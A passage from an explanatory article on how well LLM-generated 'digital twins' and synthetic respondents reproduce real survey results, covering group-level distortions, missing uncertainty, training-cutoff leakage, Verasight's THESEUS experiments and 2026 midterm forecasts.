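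For the old survey, the last column shows how often its most common answer matched a participant's. It matched individuals less well than anything else in the table, but it matched the group better than any of the twins, even though it had sampling error and the twins, as copies of the participants, did not. Richer profiles helped the twins match both individuals and the group, and cut the distance from 24.4 points to 10.6. Still, the interview twins and the survey twins matched individuals equally well, although the survey twins were about 2 points worse at matching the group.

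These results are compatible with Pew's finding that twins estimate public opinion poorly. Twins can have a relative accuracy of about 90% even if their percentages typically differ from the real ones by 10 points or more. However, the old survey is an option only for questions already asked, and pollsters are more likely to want twins for new ones.

A pollster who needs only toplines may have no reason to copy individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that estimates how populations would answer without using any interviews or individual training records. On opinion-survey questions, its percentages were about 6 points from the real ones on the same distance measure, and Claude Opus 5.5 did equally well when given a few example questions. The questions and populations differ from Park's, so this result doesn't show that the system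 would beat his twins. The system also can't predict what any one person thinks, so it couldn't fill in an answer that a particular panelist skipped. Some methods of combining synthetic answers with real ones also depend on telling people apart.

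## Exaggerated group differences, too little disagreement and too little doubt

A topline can be right even when the result for every group in the sample is wrong. Pollsters need accurate group results too, because much of what they publish is about disagreements between groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or younger and older adults. Pew's twins did especially badly on some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The other two faults Smith reports, exaggerated group differences and answers that look nearly universal, can have the same cause.

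### How disagreement moves from within groups to between them

Suppose a country consists of two equally large groups, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B support a policy. An LLM that associates group A with support and group B with opposition might simulate support as 85% in group A and 15% in group B. Overall support would be 50% among both the people and their digital twins, so a pollster who checked only that figure would find no error. But the result for each group would be off by 25 points, and the gap between the groups would be 70 points instead of 20.

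Statisticians describe this with the law of total variance, which splits the variance of all the answers into two parts:

**total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages**

If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, the variance within each group of people is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The group averages lie 0.1 above and below the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 0.25, and group membership accounts for 4% of it. Among the twins, the variance within each group is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Their group averages lie 0.35 above and below the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.35² = 0.1225. The total is again 0.25, but group membership accounts for 49% of it.

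The total variance of yes-or-no answers is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the topline share answering yes, so it depends only on the topline. If a synthetic survey gets the topline right but overstates the variance between groups, it must understate the variance within them by the same amount.

Two random people from group A would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and a person from A and a person from B would disagree 52% of the time, so real people disagree barely more across the groups than within them. Among the twins, the figures are 25.5% and 74.5%, which would suggest a deeply divided country.

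Pushing each group towards its majority answer has a different effect when both groups have the same majority answer. For example, 80% of group A and 60% of group B would say yes to the second question in the table.

| | Group A, yes | Group B, yes | Topline | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1, people | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
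| Question 1, twins | 85% | 15% | 50% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Question 2, people | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Question 2, twins | 99% | 85% | 92% | 0.07 | 0.005 |

On the second question, the twins make a 70% majority look nearly universal, which shrinks the gap between the groups from 20 points to 14. So the same tendency can exaggerate group differences on one question and understate them on another.

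In *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (December 2026), Ratto gave demographic personas to three leading LLMs and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The LLMs compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Morris and colleagues found that Verasight's twins pulled party groups towards an even split.

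Ratto also compared the LLMs with a method that requires no AI, giving every group the survey's overall average. On average, this was more accurate than the LLMs' answers for specific groups, so anyone who already knew the survey's topline would have done better to use it for every group. In the first invented question, the overall average of 50% would miss each group by 10 points, while the twins miss by 25. Suppose a group really differs from the average by *d* points and the LLM puts the difference at *k* × *d*. If the LLM's topline is right, its error for the group is |*k* − 1| × *d*. This is larger than *d* only if *k* is above 2 or below 0, meaning the LLM more than doubles the group's real difference or gets its direction wrong. Ratto's result doesn't show that the LLMs usually did either, because errors in their toplines also count against them in this comparison.

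The direction of the error also depended on a question's topic. The LLMs erased real differences between groups on some questions about access to services and other parts of daily life, but on others they exaggerated the differences by education, sex and race found in the survey data. A company or government agency that used such answers to plan a service could therefore miss a group that has trouble getting it and overestimate how much that group's opinions differ from everyone else's.

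### Which groups the errors affect most

Other tests have found high errors for some of the same groups as Pew's. The LLMs Ratto tested were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reports that Verasight's first test of AI respondents found an average error of 8 points for demographic subgroups. Briefly's *Real polling asks real people, unlike synthetic sampling* quotes the results and singles out Black respondents as a group with notable errors. Futurism quotes Morris as saying of AI respondents that "we do not trust them at all" to represent key groups.

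Some of an 8-point error could be chance, though. Verasight collected 1,500 AI answers, so a group that makes up 12% of the sample would have 180 members. Suppose the group is evenly split and each AI respondent answers yes or no at random with exactly the right probability. The AI and human percentages would still differ by about 4 points on average, because both would vary by chance. For larger groups, such as women, the difference would be about 2 points. The 8-point average is too large for chance alone, but one large error for one small group is weaker evidence than it looks. Pew's conclusion is about groups for which the errors were large in general, which is harder to attribute to chance.

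Pollsters can easily overlook errors for small groups because they barely affect the overall result. If the twins for one-eighth of the sample are 20 points off and the rest are accurate, the overall result is off by only 2.5 points. Twins would be most useful for small groups, where pollsters have the least human data, but that lack of data also makes the twins' answers hardest to check. A survey of 5,000 people, for example, includes only about 625 from a group of this size.

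The errors for Republicans need a different explanation, since Republicans are a large group and researchers survey their opinions constantly. One possibility is that LLMs lean left and so do the twins built on them. Bisbee and colleagues found that when they asked ChatGPT to answer as an "average" citizen, its answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. In Verasight's first test, even the best LLM overstated disapproval of Trump. Peng and colleagues' twins also leaned left on several issues, and their answers were closer to the LLM's default answers than to those of the people they were meant to represent.

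Stereotyping and a left-leaning default would push Republican twins in opposite directions. Suppose 40% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats support a policy. Stereotyping might lower support among Republican twins to 20%, while a left-leaning default might raise it to 60%. The absolute error is 20 points either way, but a campaign would draw opposite conclusions from the two results. To tell the two biases apart, a researcher has to look at the direction of the error on each question as well as its size.

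A left-leaning default could explain why errors are larger for Republicans than for Democrats. If the LLM's default answer is close to what most Democrats think, drifting towards it changes the Republican twins' answers much more than the Democratic twins' answers. But this drift would also bring the two parties closer together, so it can't explain exaggerated differences between them. An LLM may drift towards its default on some questions and stereotype on others, so an average over many questions could include both kinds of error.

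LLMs also have difficulty simulating people whose traits seem to predict different answers. A Black Republican, for example, is of a race that an LLM associates with one party but belongs to the other. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy drops for less common groups such as this one. In Bisbee and colleagues' study, Black Republicans were among those whose AI personas gave especially extreme answers. A twin's long profile gives the LLM more information than a persona does, but the answers still depend on how much weight it gives each fact.

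### Too little variety in the answers

Bisbee and colleagues provided much of the early evidence that AI respondents agree with one another too much. They used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old, and based their personas on 7,530 people who took part in the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020. Each persona included the person's age, sex, race, education, income, marital status, party, ideology, voter registration and interest in politics. The personas rated 16 groups, such as liberals, Muslims and the Republican Party, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The study created 30 synthetic respondents for each real one, which produced 3.6 million ratings.

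ChatGPT's overall averages put the groups in roughly the right order of popularity. Each was within one standard deviation of the human average, but that is a loose standard because a standard deviation on these questions was around 20 points. ChatGPT's ratings varied much less than people's, especially for racial and religious groups. When the researchers split the personas by party, each party's average ratings were often 10 to 20 points too extreme. Democratic personas, in particular, liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

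A researcher who relied on these answers to plan a study could recruit far too few people. In 2012, Americans who supported a party rated it 47.4 points higher than the other party, on average. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a study would need to detect the change in this gap since then. In the human data for 2016 and 2020, the gap had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In the ChatGPT data, it had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of only 16.1. Based on the ChatGPT figures, a study would need 33 people to have a 99% chance of detecting the change. Based on the human figures, it would need about 300, and a study of 33 would have about a 30% chance.

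Low variety can also hide links between traits and opinions, or create links that don't exist. Bisbee and colleagues ran 22 regressions on both the human data and the ChatGPT data, one for each of 11 rated groups in each of two survey years. A regression estimates how an answer changes with one trait when the others stay the same, such as how much more warmly women rate immigrants than men of the same age, race, party and income do. For 48% of the coefficients (the estimated effects of single traits), the human and ChatGPT results differed by a statistically significant amount. Of those, 32% had opposite signs in the two datasets, which is about 15% of all the coefficients.

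If the two sources had agreed, only about 5% of the coefficients would have differed significantly by chance. But with thousands of respondents, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the reversed signs are better evidence of a practical problem than the 48% of coefficients that differed. ChatGPT did best on the effect of ideology, which came close to the human figure on many questions. The persona stated the person's ideology outright, and political writing is full of statements about what liberals and conservatives like.

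In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared answers from 28 LLMs with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. They measured how closely a person's opinions are linked to one another, which political scientists call constraint. One of their measures is the share of variation in the answers that a single scale, such as left to right, could explain. If everyone who opposed abortion also opposed gun control and higher taxes, that share would be very high. Real people often hold combinations of opinions that don't fit such a neat pattern.

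As their title indicates, Barrie and Cerina concluded that AI personas distort this structure. A synthetic survey could distort it even if every topline were accurate, because toplines don't depend on which people hold which combinations of opinions. That would matter to a campaign that wanted to know how many voters agree with it on taxes but not on abortion.

LLMs can also miss unpopular answers. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Verasight surveyed 2,000 American adults and had an LLM predict their answers from their demographic traits. On questions that let people choose several options, the LLM selected certain options less than 1% of the time even though more than 5% of people had chosen them. About 13 million people make up 5% of American adults. An option can have 8% support in every group without being the most likely answer for anyone, so an LLM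 that always gives the most likely answer will never choose it.

Answers with too little variety can make a synthetic survey look more reliable than it is, because repeating it will give nearly the same percentages whether or not they are right. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a test by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who repeated a survey on plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing people's.

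### "Not sure" and wrong answers

Real survey respondents often have no opinion, or don't know the answer to a factual question. Pew devoted a separate chapter of its report to how synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge. In Verasight's first test, about 3% of people chose the "don't know/not sure" option on the question about Trump's performance, but the best LLM almost never did.

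Missing 3% of the answers on a question about a well-known president does little harm, but the effect is larger on topics that fewer people have thought about. Suppose 40% of people support an obscure trade bill, 30% oppose it and 30% aren't sure. If the twins never choose "not sure" and otherwise split in the same proportions as people with an opinion, 57% of them will support the bill and 43% will oppose it. The synthetic survey would show majority support for a bill that most people don't support. It would also hide that many people could still change their minds, which may be the most useful result for a campaign.

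LLMs also tend not to express doubt in other settings. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes an LLM that was told to give a person's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The tests that developers use to measure progress may be part of the explanation. According to a table in OpenAI's research, nine out of ten widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know". A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options, by contrast, scores a quarter of a point on average. Developers who select and train LLMs for high scores on such tests may therefore end up with LLMs that guess.

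This explains only part of the problem, because a twin is supposed to express the doubts of the person it copies, which have little to do with the LLM's own uncertainty. An LLM might have plenty of information about a trade bill and still need to answer "not sure" for a man who has never heard of it. It might also be unable to predict a woman's opinion of the bill, even though her profile shows that she follows trade policy closely and almost certainly has one. "Not sure" would be a poor answer for her, even if it accurately described the LLM's uncertainty. Getting an LLM to express its own uncertainty more often would not necessarily improve its answers in either case.

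The same problem is easier to see with factual questions. Suppose a survey asks how many justices sit on the Supreme Court and offers four answers. If 40% of people know the answer and the rest guess at random, about 55% will get it right. The correct answer usually appears many times in an LLM's training text, so the LLM gives it a very high probability. If every twin then answers correctly, the synthetic survey overstates public knowledge by 45 points. Researchers call this a hyper-accuracy distortion, and Peng and colleagues' twins also showed it.

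To do better, the LLM would have to estimate how likely this particular person is to know the answer and, if the person doesn't, choose a plausible mistake. Choosing the mistake is difficult because people share misconceptions, which make some wrong answers much more popular than others. The correct answer also appears in ordinary text far more often than information about how many people choose each wrong one. Bisbee and colleagues told ChatGPT to use only the political knowledge that the person would have. This instruction makes the task clear, but the LLM still has to work out what the person knows, and a profile of opinions and demographic facts may contain few clues.

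An LLM can also overdo its imitation of ignorance. Suppose that 70% of college graduates and 45% of other adults would answer a question correctly. If the LLM associates a degree with knowledge, it may have all the graduates answer correctly and all the others answer wrongly. That would turn a 25-point gap into a 100-point gap, an extreme case of the exaggerated group differences described above. Researchers have to look at the results by education to check for this, because the errors for the two groups partly cancel in the overall result.

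Too much knowledge may also affect the twins' answers to opinion questions. The vaccine question in Twin-2K-500 has no factually correct answer, but anyone who only compares the two risks of death will accept the vaccine, as nearly all the twins did. People who refuse may distrust the numbers or feel worse about a death caused by their action than by their inaction. Twins that only compare the risks will miss this disagreement.

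Human surveys may be starting to lose some of their "don't know" answers too. In five experiments for *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions and let them decline to answer. They designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to decline, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unprompted. People with the advice answered more questions but were right only about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for accuracy and penalising mistakes made them decline more often, but still much less often than people without AI.

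Some people already use AI tools when they fill in online surveys. If they let an LLM answer questions they would otherwise have skipped, the human results will look more like the synthetic ones, and digital twins will seem more accurate than they are. The problem should be smaller for questions about personal opinions than for factual ones, since people have less reason to look up their own opinions.

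### Possible causes

Stereotypes in the training text are the most obvious explanation for exaggerated differences. Writers tend to mention a group's opinions when they are distinctive. An article about gun control is more likely to quote a Republican who opposes it than one who has mixed feelings, and people with mixed feelings are less likely to write about the subject. An LLM trained on such text could correctly predict which way each group leans but greatly overestimate how far. Peng and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the answers from their full twins were closer to the answers from twins given only demographic facts than to the real people's answers.

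The evidence is indirect, however, because these studies compared finished LLMs with people and didn't test the effect of changing the training text. Ratto's results also suggest that stereotypes in public text aren't the whole explanation. Different LLMs distorted groups in different ways, sometimes misrepresenting the same group in different directions on the same question. AI companies use a lot of the same public text, so if stereotypes in that text were the only cause, their LLMs should make more similar mistakes. The differences must come partly from the rest of the data or from how each company trains its LLM.

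After an LLM has learned from text, its developer usually trains it further to give answers that people rate highly or that score well on tests. This training could reduce variety, because it rewards the best answer to a question, while a synthetic survey needs a realistic mix of answers. Scoring twins by how many people's answers they match can create the same incentive, because always giving the most likely answer matches more people than answering in realistic proportions. In the first example, if the profiles contained no relevant information besides group, twins would match the most answers by all saying yes in group A and all saying no in group B. Each group's result would be 40 points off, but the topline would still be 50%, so checking it would not reveal the errors.

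Bisbee and colleagues' comparison of LLMs can't isolate the effect of this further training, because all three models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and Falcon-40B-Instruct) had been through it. A proper test would put the same questions to one LLM before and after the training and compare the variety of its answers. Researchers can also check whether the problem lies in how they collect the answers. If an LLM gives "yes" a probability of 60% but writes "yes" every time, a researcher can recover the missing variety by reading the probabilities directly. This won't help if the LLM gives "yes" a probability of 99%.

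A third possible cause is that the training text contains too little information about some groups. That would fit the lower accuracy Ratto found for poorer people and minorities, if less of the text is by or about them. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a London School of Economics dissertation, compared survey data from 600 people in the United States and Egypt with 18 synthetic datasets from GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The synthetic answers were considerably less accurate for Egyptians than for Americans. The training text presumably covers Egypt less, but the two countries also differ in language, politics and religion, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the amount of text. A shortage of text is unlikely to explain Pew's errors on Republicans, who appear in a huge amount of American political writing.

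The profile can also contain too little information. Researchers have tested this more directly, by adding facts to the prompt and measuring the effect. Longer profiles reduced the distortions in Park and colleagues' twins but made little difference to Peng and colleagues' twins, whose profiles were less relevant to the questions. This suggests that some stereotyping happens because the LLM has little other relevant information about the person.

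A long profile still leaves out most of what makes people disagree about a new topic. Even the conventional model that Peng and colleagues trained could explain at most about 8% of the variation between people. If a twin always gives the best guess from such a profile, most of the remaining 92% disappears from the results. The LLM could restore the variety by choosing answers at random in the same proportions as each group's real answers, but those proportions are what the pollster is trying to find out.

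## Familiar questions and new ones

Pollsters often commission a survey because something has just happened and nobody knows what the public thinks of it. Pew's report covers these questions, which Smith calls "timely and topical", in a separate chapter. An LLM learns from published text, which contains thousands of polls about the president but none about a bill that a senator introduced last week. A synthetic survey can therefore do well on questions about the president and badly on questions about the bill, and a test that covers only familiar subjects will make the method look better than it is.

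### Remembered polls and the training cutoff

Suppose polls have put a president's approval at about 41% for months. An LLM trained on reports of those polls could produce a synthetic survey with 41% approval by repeating that figure, or by combining what journalists have written about each party's supporters. The result might match the next human poll, but it wouldn't show that the LLM can predict how people respond to something new. The pollster would also learn very little from it, since the earlier polls are already public. On a familiar question, synthetic respondents are useful only if they are more accurate than the latest published poll. None of the twins in Park's study came as close to the participants' percentages as a two-year-old survey did.

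The text that an LLM learns from ends at a certain date, its training cutoff. If researchers test the LLM on a poll or election from before that date, the answer may be in the training text. Verasight raises this objection to most earlier tests, including its own, because they can't separate skill from memory. Argyle's early study of GPT-3 did include one election, in 2020, from after OpenAI had trained the LLM. GPT-3's error was larger for that election than for the 2012 or 2016 election. Memory of the older elections could explain the difference, but so could chance, since there are only three elections to compare.

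Using a question from after the cutoff prevents one kind of leak, but the answer can leak in other ways. An LLM with web search can look it up. A profile can contain a closely related answer, like the teacher's view of Chinese tariffs. Researchers can also leak the answer without noticing. If they try ten prompts, compare the results of each with the human answers and publish the best one, they have used the true answers to choose the prompt. In a fair test, they would settle the LLM, the prompt and the analysis in advance, block web searches, and store the synthetic answers before anyone has the human results.

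Even a question asked after an LLM's training cutoff may have a familiar answer. If the president's approval is 40% a year after the cutoff, an LLM that still produces 41% is off by only one point, despite having no information about that year. If a scandal has cut approval to 33%, the same LLM is off by eight points. The most informative tests use questions on which opinion has changed or that no pollster has asked before.

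### Verasight's first three experiments

Morris and colleagues ran four experiments over about a year for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, and published the last in June 2026. In the first, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM from OpenAI, short descriptions of 1,500 survey respondents. Two of the three questions were common in American polls: approval of Trump, and the "generic ballot", which asks which party's candidate people would vote for in Congress. The third, a new question, asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes can be built, or leave the rules alone. The LLM missed Trump's approval by about four points. On zoning, it put the wrong option ahead. It also overstated support for both options, which was possible because hardly any synthetic respondents said they didn't know.

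The good overall result on Trump's approval hid many mistakes about individuals. About 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump had a synthetic counterpart who approved. The error averaged roughly 15 points among Black and Hispanic respondents and reached 30 points in some small subgroups.

In the second experiment, the researchers switched to a newer LLM and added each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. The generic ballot estimate improved, but the approval estimate got worse, and Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* puts the error on attitudes to immigration at 11.3 points. The extra facts were relevant, since a person's view of tariffs should help predict their view of immigration. Morris and colleagues point out that an ordinary regression learns from survey data how strongly one answer predicts another, whereas an LLM infers those links from text written for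 other purposes. The LLM may give a new fact far too much weight.

Morris and Leff explain in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that Verasight asked outside pollsters and market researchers to submit questions for the third experiment, which left the company less room to pick ones an LLM would get wrong. The main analysis covered 52 questions on health care, education, technology, society, politics and everyday life, with 2,000 respondents. The mean absolute error was 14.5 points across 305 answer options.

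That average understates the problem, because most of these questions had many options. There were 305 options across 52 questions, so the errors add up to about 85 points per question. Moving 1% of respondents from one option to another can remove one point of error from both, so about 43% of the synthetic respondents would have to change their answer to match the human results. By the same measure, the twins in Park's study that had only demographic facts were 24 points from the participants, though on different questions and with a different LLM. Verasight also left out questions that allowed several answers, because the LLM did so badly on them.

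### A stronger synthetic poll

The fourth experiment tested a system called THESEUS, which Morris and colleagues designed to give the method its best chance. They built it in five steps:

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and copied each person's age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. They added facts about each person's area, such as its median income and its vote in 2020.
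3. They used statistical models to assign each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a main source of news. The models had learned from about 15,000 real interviews.
4. They gave each description to GPT-5.4 and asked for the probability of every answer to 16 questions. A respondent might have a 65% chance of approving of Trump, a 30% chance of disapproving and a 5% chance of not knowing.
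5. They weighted the results to match the population on demographics and political attitudes.

Verasight's "digital twins" each combine a census respondent's background with attitudes that a model predicted, so none of them copies one real person. The system isn't especially cheap, since 15,000 interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel.

Across the 16 questions, the mean absolute error was 6.6 points. The table shows ten of these questions. Its last column gives the share of respondents who would have to change their answer, which is the average error multiplied by the number of options and divided by two.

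| Question | Options | Average error (points) | Would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party's candidate for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Whether military operations in Iran are a good use of taxes | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Pardons for the January 6 attack | 3 | 5.4 | 8% |
| Higher taxes on corporations and high earners | 6 | 6.1 | 18% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
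| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Willingness to vote for a new party | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| Federal budget trade-off | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| How much people had heard about the strike on Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

The errors on the first two questions are close to what chance alone would produce in a human poll. Morris and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from their real survey data and measuring how much each sample differed from the full results. On most of the other questions, the synthetic errors were well above what chance would produce. The largest average error is about seven times the smallest, or closer to twelve times in the last column, which adjusts for the number of options.

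Verasight concludes that the method works only on questions everyone already polls. The evidence fits that, but Morris and colleagues also give another explanation. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in Trump approval and the generic ballot. THESEUS assigned all three traits to every respondent and then weighted the sample to match real data on political attitudes, so the respondents' descriptions were almost enough to determine the answers to these two questions. A simple regression on party and past vote would probably do about as well, without an LLM or memorized poll results.

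The two explanations are hard to separate because the most frequently polled questions tend to be the most partisan. The questions about military action help a little. The Iran question asks for a judgement, which people can base on their opinion of the president, and the error was moderate. The Venezuela question asks how much people had seen, read or heard about the American strike in January 2026, which came after GPT-5.4's training data ended. The question described the strike and the capture of President Maduro, so the LLM had the basic facts. But it had no information about how much attention the story received, and party loyalty is a poor guide to that.

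Statehood for Washington, D.C., fits neither explanation well. It is an old issue on which the parties disagree, yet the average error was 8.8 points. The prompt may have contributed to the error. It told the LLM to expect 18% to 35% of people to answer "don't know" on little-discussed policies, and it gave statehood as an example. If the real share was outside that range, the instruction made the estimate worse.

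The instruction also makes it harder to say what a fair test would be. According to Morris and colleagues, the LLM never saw the answers it had to predict. But the prompt included the researchers' expectations about how often people say "don't know" on different kinds of question. A pollster with a truly new question would have to guess which range applies.

### Adding news, and the errors by party

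Raising the number of synthetic respondents tenfold barely changed THESEUS's error, which was mostly systematic. Morris and colleagues tried adding a news briefing to the prompts, in case the LLM's information was out of date, but the estimates got worse on most questions. The LLM treated the briefing, and the national percentages it inferred from it, as instructions for how each respondent should answer. For example, if the briefing suggested that 60% of Americans oppose a strike, the LLM might give every respondent about a 60% chance of opposing it, whether Republican or Democrat.

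Another way of adding outside information did help, especially on recent events. The researchers asked the LLM to research a topic and estimate the national percentages directly, without simulating anyone. They then moved the synthetic respondents' combined result halfway towards that estimate by multiplying every respondent's odds of giving a particular answer by the same factor. Suppose one respondent has a 20% chance of saying yes and another has a 60% chance, for an average of 40%, and the direct estimate is 60%. Multiplying both respondents' odds by about 1.63 raises their chances to 29% and 71%. The average becomes 50%, halfway to the direct estimate, and the two respondents still differ.

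With this adjustment, half of the movement in the topline comes from a forecast about the whole country. If the result is accurate because of that forecast, a pollster who wants only a topline could use the forecast alone and skip the 1,000 synthetic respondents. An LLM that searches the web during the research step may also find polls on the same question. Its success would then be weak evidence that it can predict answers to a question that nobody has asked.

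The errors averaged 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample. THESEUS made each party look more evenly split than it was, and the two parties' errors partly cancelled out in the overall results.

This is the opposite of the exaggerated differences Pew found, and could be partly due to how Verasight assembled its respondents. Verasight predicted party, ideology and vote with separate models, each based on demographics and location. If the models' errors were unrelated, a synthetic Republican would be liberal, or have voted for a Democrat, more often than a real one. Digital twins of real panelists don't have this problem, because all the facts in a profile come from the same person. The party errors are therefore weak evidence about twins like Pew's.

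Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the overall error to the models that assigned attitudes, and the remaining 3.0 to the LLM. This split is only rough, because the 3.6 points measure how far the assigned attitudes were from the real ones, and a mistake about where people get their news doesn't necessarily cause an equally large mistake about deportation. The errors could also partly cancel. A cleaner test would be to give the LLM real people's attitudes and measure how much the error falls.

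### The 2026 midterm elections

The November 2026 midterms gave researchers results that couldn't have been in any LLM's training text. Verasight extended its system to 14 competitive Senate races, with 1,000 synthetic respondents per state. It adjusted the mix of respondents to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, so the synthetic poll relied partly on Pew's real respondents. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated how each synthetic respondent would vote. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

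The study measures accuracy with the root mean square error. To calculate it, researchers square the miss in each race, average the squares and take the square root. Two misses of 2 and 10 points have an average of 6 but a root mean square error of 7.2, because squaring gives the larger miss more weight. The square of this figure also splits into two parts:

**(root mean square error)² = (average error)² + variance of the errors between races**

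The average error here keeps its direction, so it shows whether the forecasts leaned towards one party. The third row of the table is calculated from the first two with this formula.

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root mean square error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Typical error after removing the lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
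| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Both methods overestimated how well Republicans would do. The synthetic forecasts' larger Republican lean accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference in squared error between the two methods. Without it, the human polls would have been more accurate by only about a point. A pollster can't subtract the lean in advance because nobody knows its size until the votes are counted. Matching the sample to the 2024 results may have contributed to the lean if voters later moved towards the Democrats. Verasight used preliminary returns from two days after the election, so the final count could change the figures slightly.

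Fourteen races also provide less evidence than fourteen independent tests would, because a national shift towards one party affects them all. A method that misses the shift will err in the same direction almost everywhere. The difference in winners called was one race. But the human polls had problems too. Dimock wrote shortly before the election that fake respondents, synthetic surveys and unknowns about the election made these midterms uniquely hard to poll.

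Verasight also compared its synthetic voters with the real voters in the CNN Voter Poll. The synthetic results generally got the direction of differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. The errors were largest for young voters, people who had not voted in 2024, and independents who leaned towards neither party. Past votes and party loyalty reveal the least about these people, which fits the pattern in THESEUS's results.

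In *Polling Without People*, political scientists Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tried to make synthetic voters more realistic by imitating the steps a person goes through when answering a survey. They gave the voters life stories and memories of important events, and showed news to some of them. The LLM then worked through questions about turnout and candidate choice in stages. To estimate results for the country and for each House district, the researchers used a standard method that predicts how each type of voter will vote and weights the predictions by how many such voters live in each place.

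The added detail moved the estimates towards the Democrats, in the direction of the human polls, but too far. The synthetic voters gave Democrats a national lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues assigned the news at random, so they could measure its effect. Synthetic voters who formed their answers from news favoured Democrats by more than those who saw none, although the size of the difference was very uncertain. The news probably took the estimate further from the polls, much as the news briefing made most of THESEUS's estimates worse.

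The 10-point gap is measured against other polls, not the election result. If the House polls leaned Republican by 3.8 points, as the Senate averages did, the Democrats' true lead would have been about 12.5 points and the synthetic estimate about 6 points too high, which is still a large miss. The two midterm studies also erred in opposite directions. Verasight's synthetic voters were too Republican and these were too Democratic, so a pollster can't fix a synthetic poll by assuming that LLMs always lean left and shifting every result to the right.

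Companies that make digital twins can argue that neither study tested a product like theirs. The polling company YouGov (2026) says its twins are better because they rest on a "rich, continuously updated and verifiable understanding of real people". Its report makes a general case for the product and doesn't address the midterm results. Frequent updates could help with the problem THESEUS had on Venezuela, since a twin whose profile includes last week's answers has some information about last week's events. But the company has to keep surveying people to get those answers, and a new question can still be about something those answers don't cover.

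### What an election leaves untested

An election forecast can be accurate without measuring anyone's opinion. Political scientists have long predicted results from the state of the economy, the president's party and earlier votes, and some do it without any polls. An LLM's training data contains a great deal about all of these. Greenwood makes a similar distinction in *Campaigns & Elections*, writing that synthetic respondents may offer some useful predictions but are fundamentally different from people. A good election forecast would show that an LLM can combine public information about voting, but not that it can predict what people think about zoning, a topic with much less public information.

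Unlike most issue surveys, election forecasts also require predicting who will vote, as well as whom they prefer. A synthetic sample could match the preferences of all adults perfectly and still miss the result because the turnout estimate was wrong. Opinions can change in the last five weeks of a campaign, too. Turnout or late changes of mind may account for some of the error in both Verasight's Senate forecasts and the polling averages.

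Unlike election results, the results of an issue survey depend on how the question is worded. THESEUS's deportation question was about removing all undocumented immigrants, regardless of whether they had committed other crimes or how long they had lived in the country. Someone who supports "more deportations" might well say no to that. An LLM trained on dozens of deportation polls therefore still has to predict how people will respond to this particular wording, and the percentages from differently worded polls could mislead it.

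Verasight has also generated synthetic answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey whose results weren't yet public when Verasight published its Senate report. Once the results are public, researchers will be able to compare them with answers the LLM generated without access to those results.

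## Changing the model, the prompt or the training

Pew built its main set of digital twins with one LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, so the twins' errors could reflect a weakness of that LLM instead of the method. One chapter of Pew's report covers how the results change with the AI model. Smith presents the overall conclusion as one about synthetic surveys with digital twins, not about Claude.

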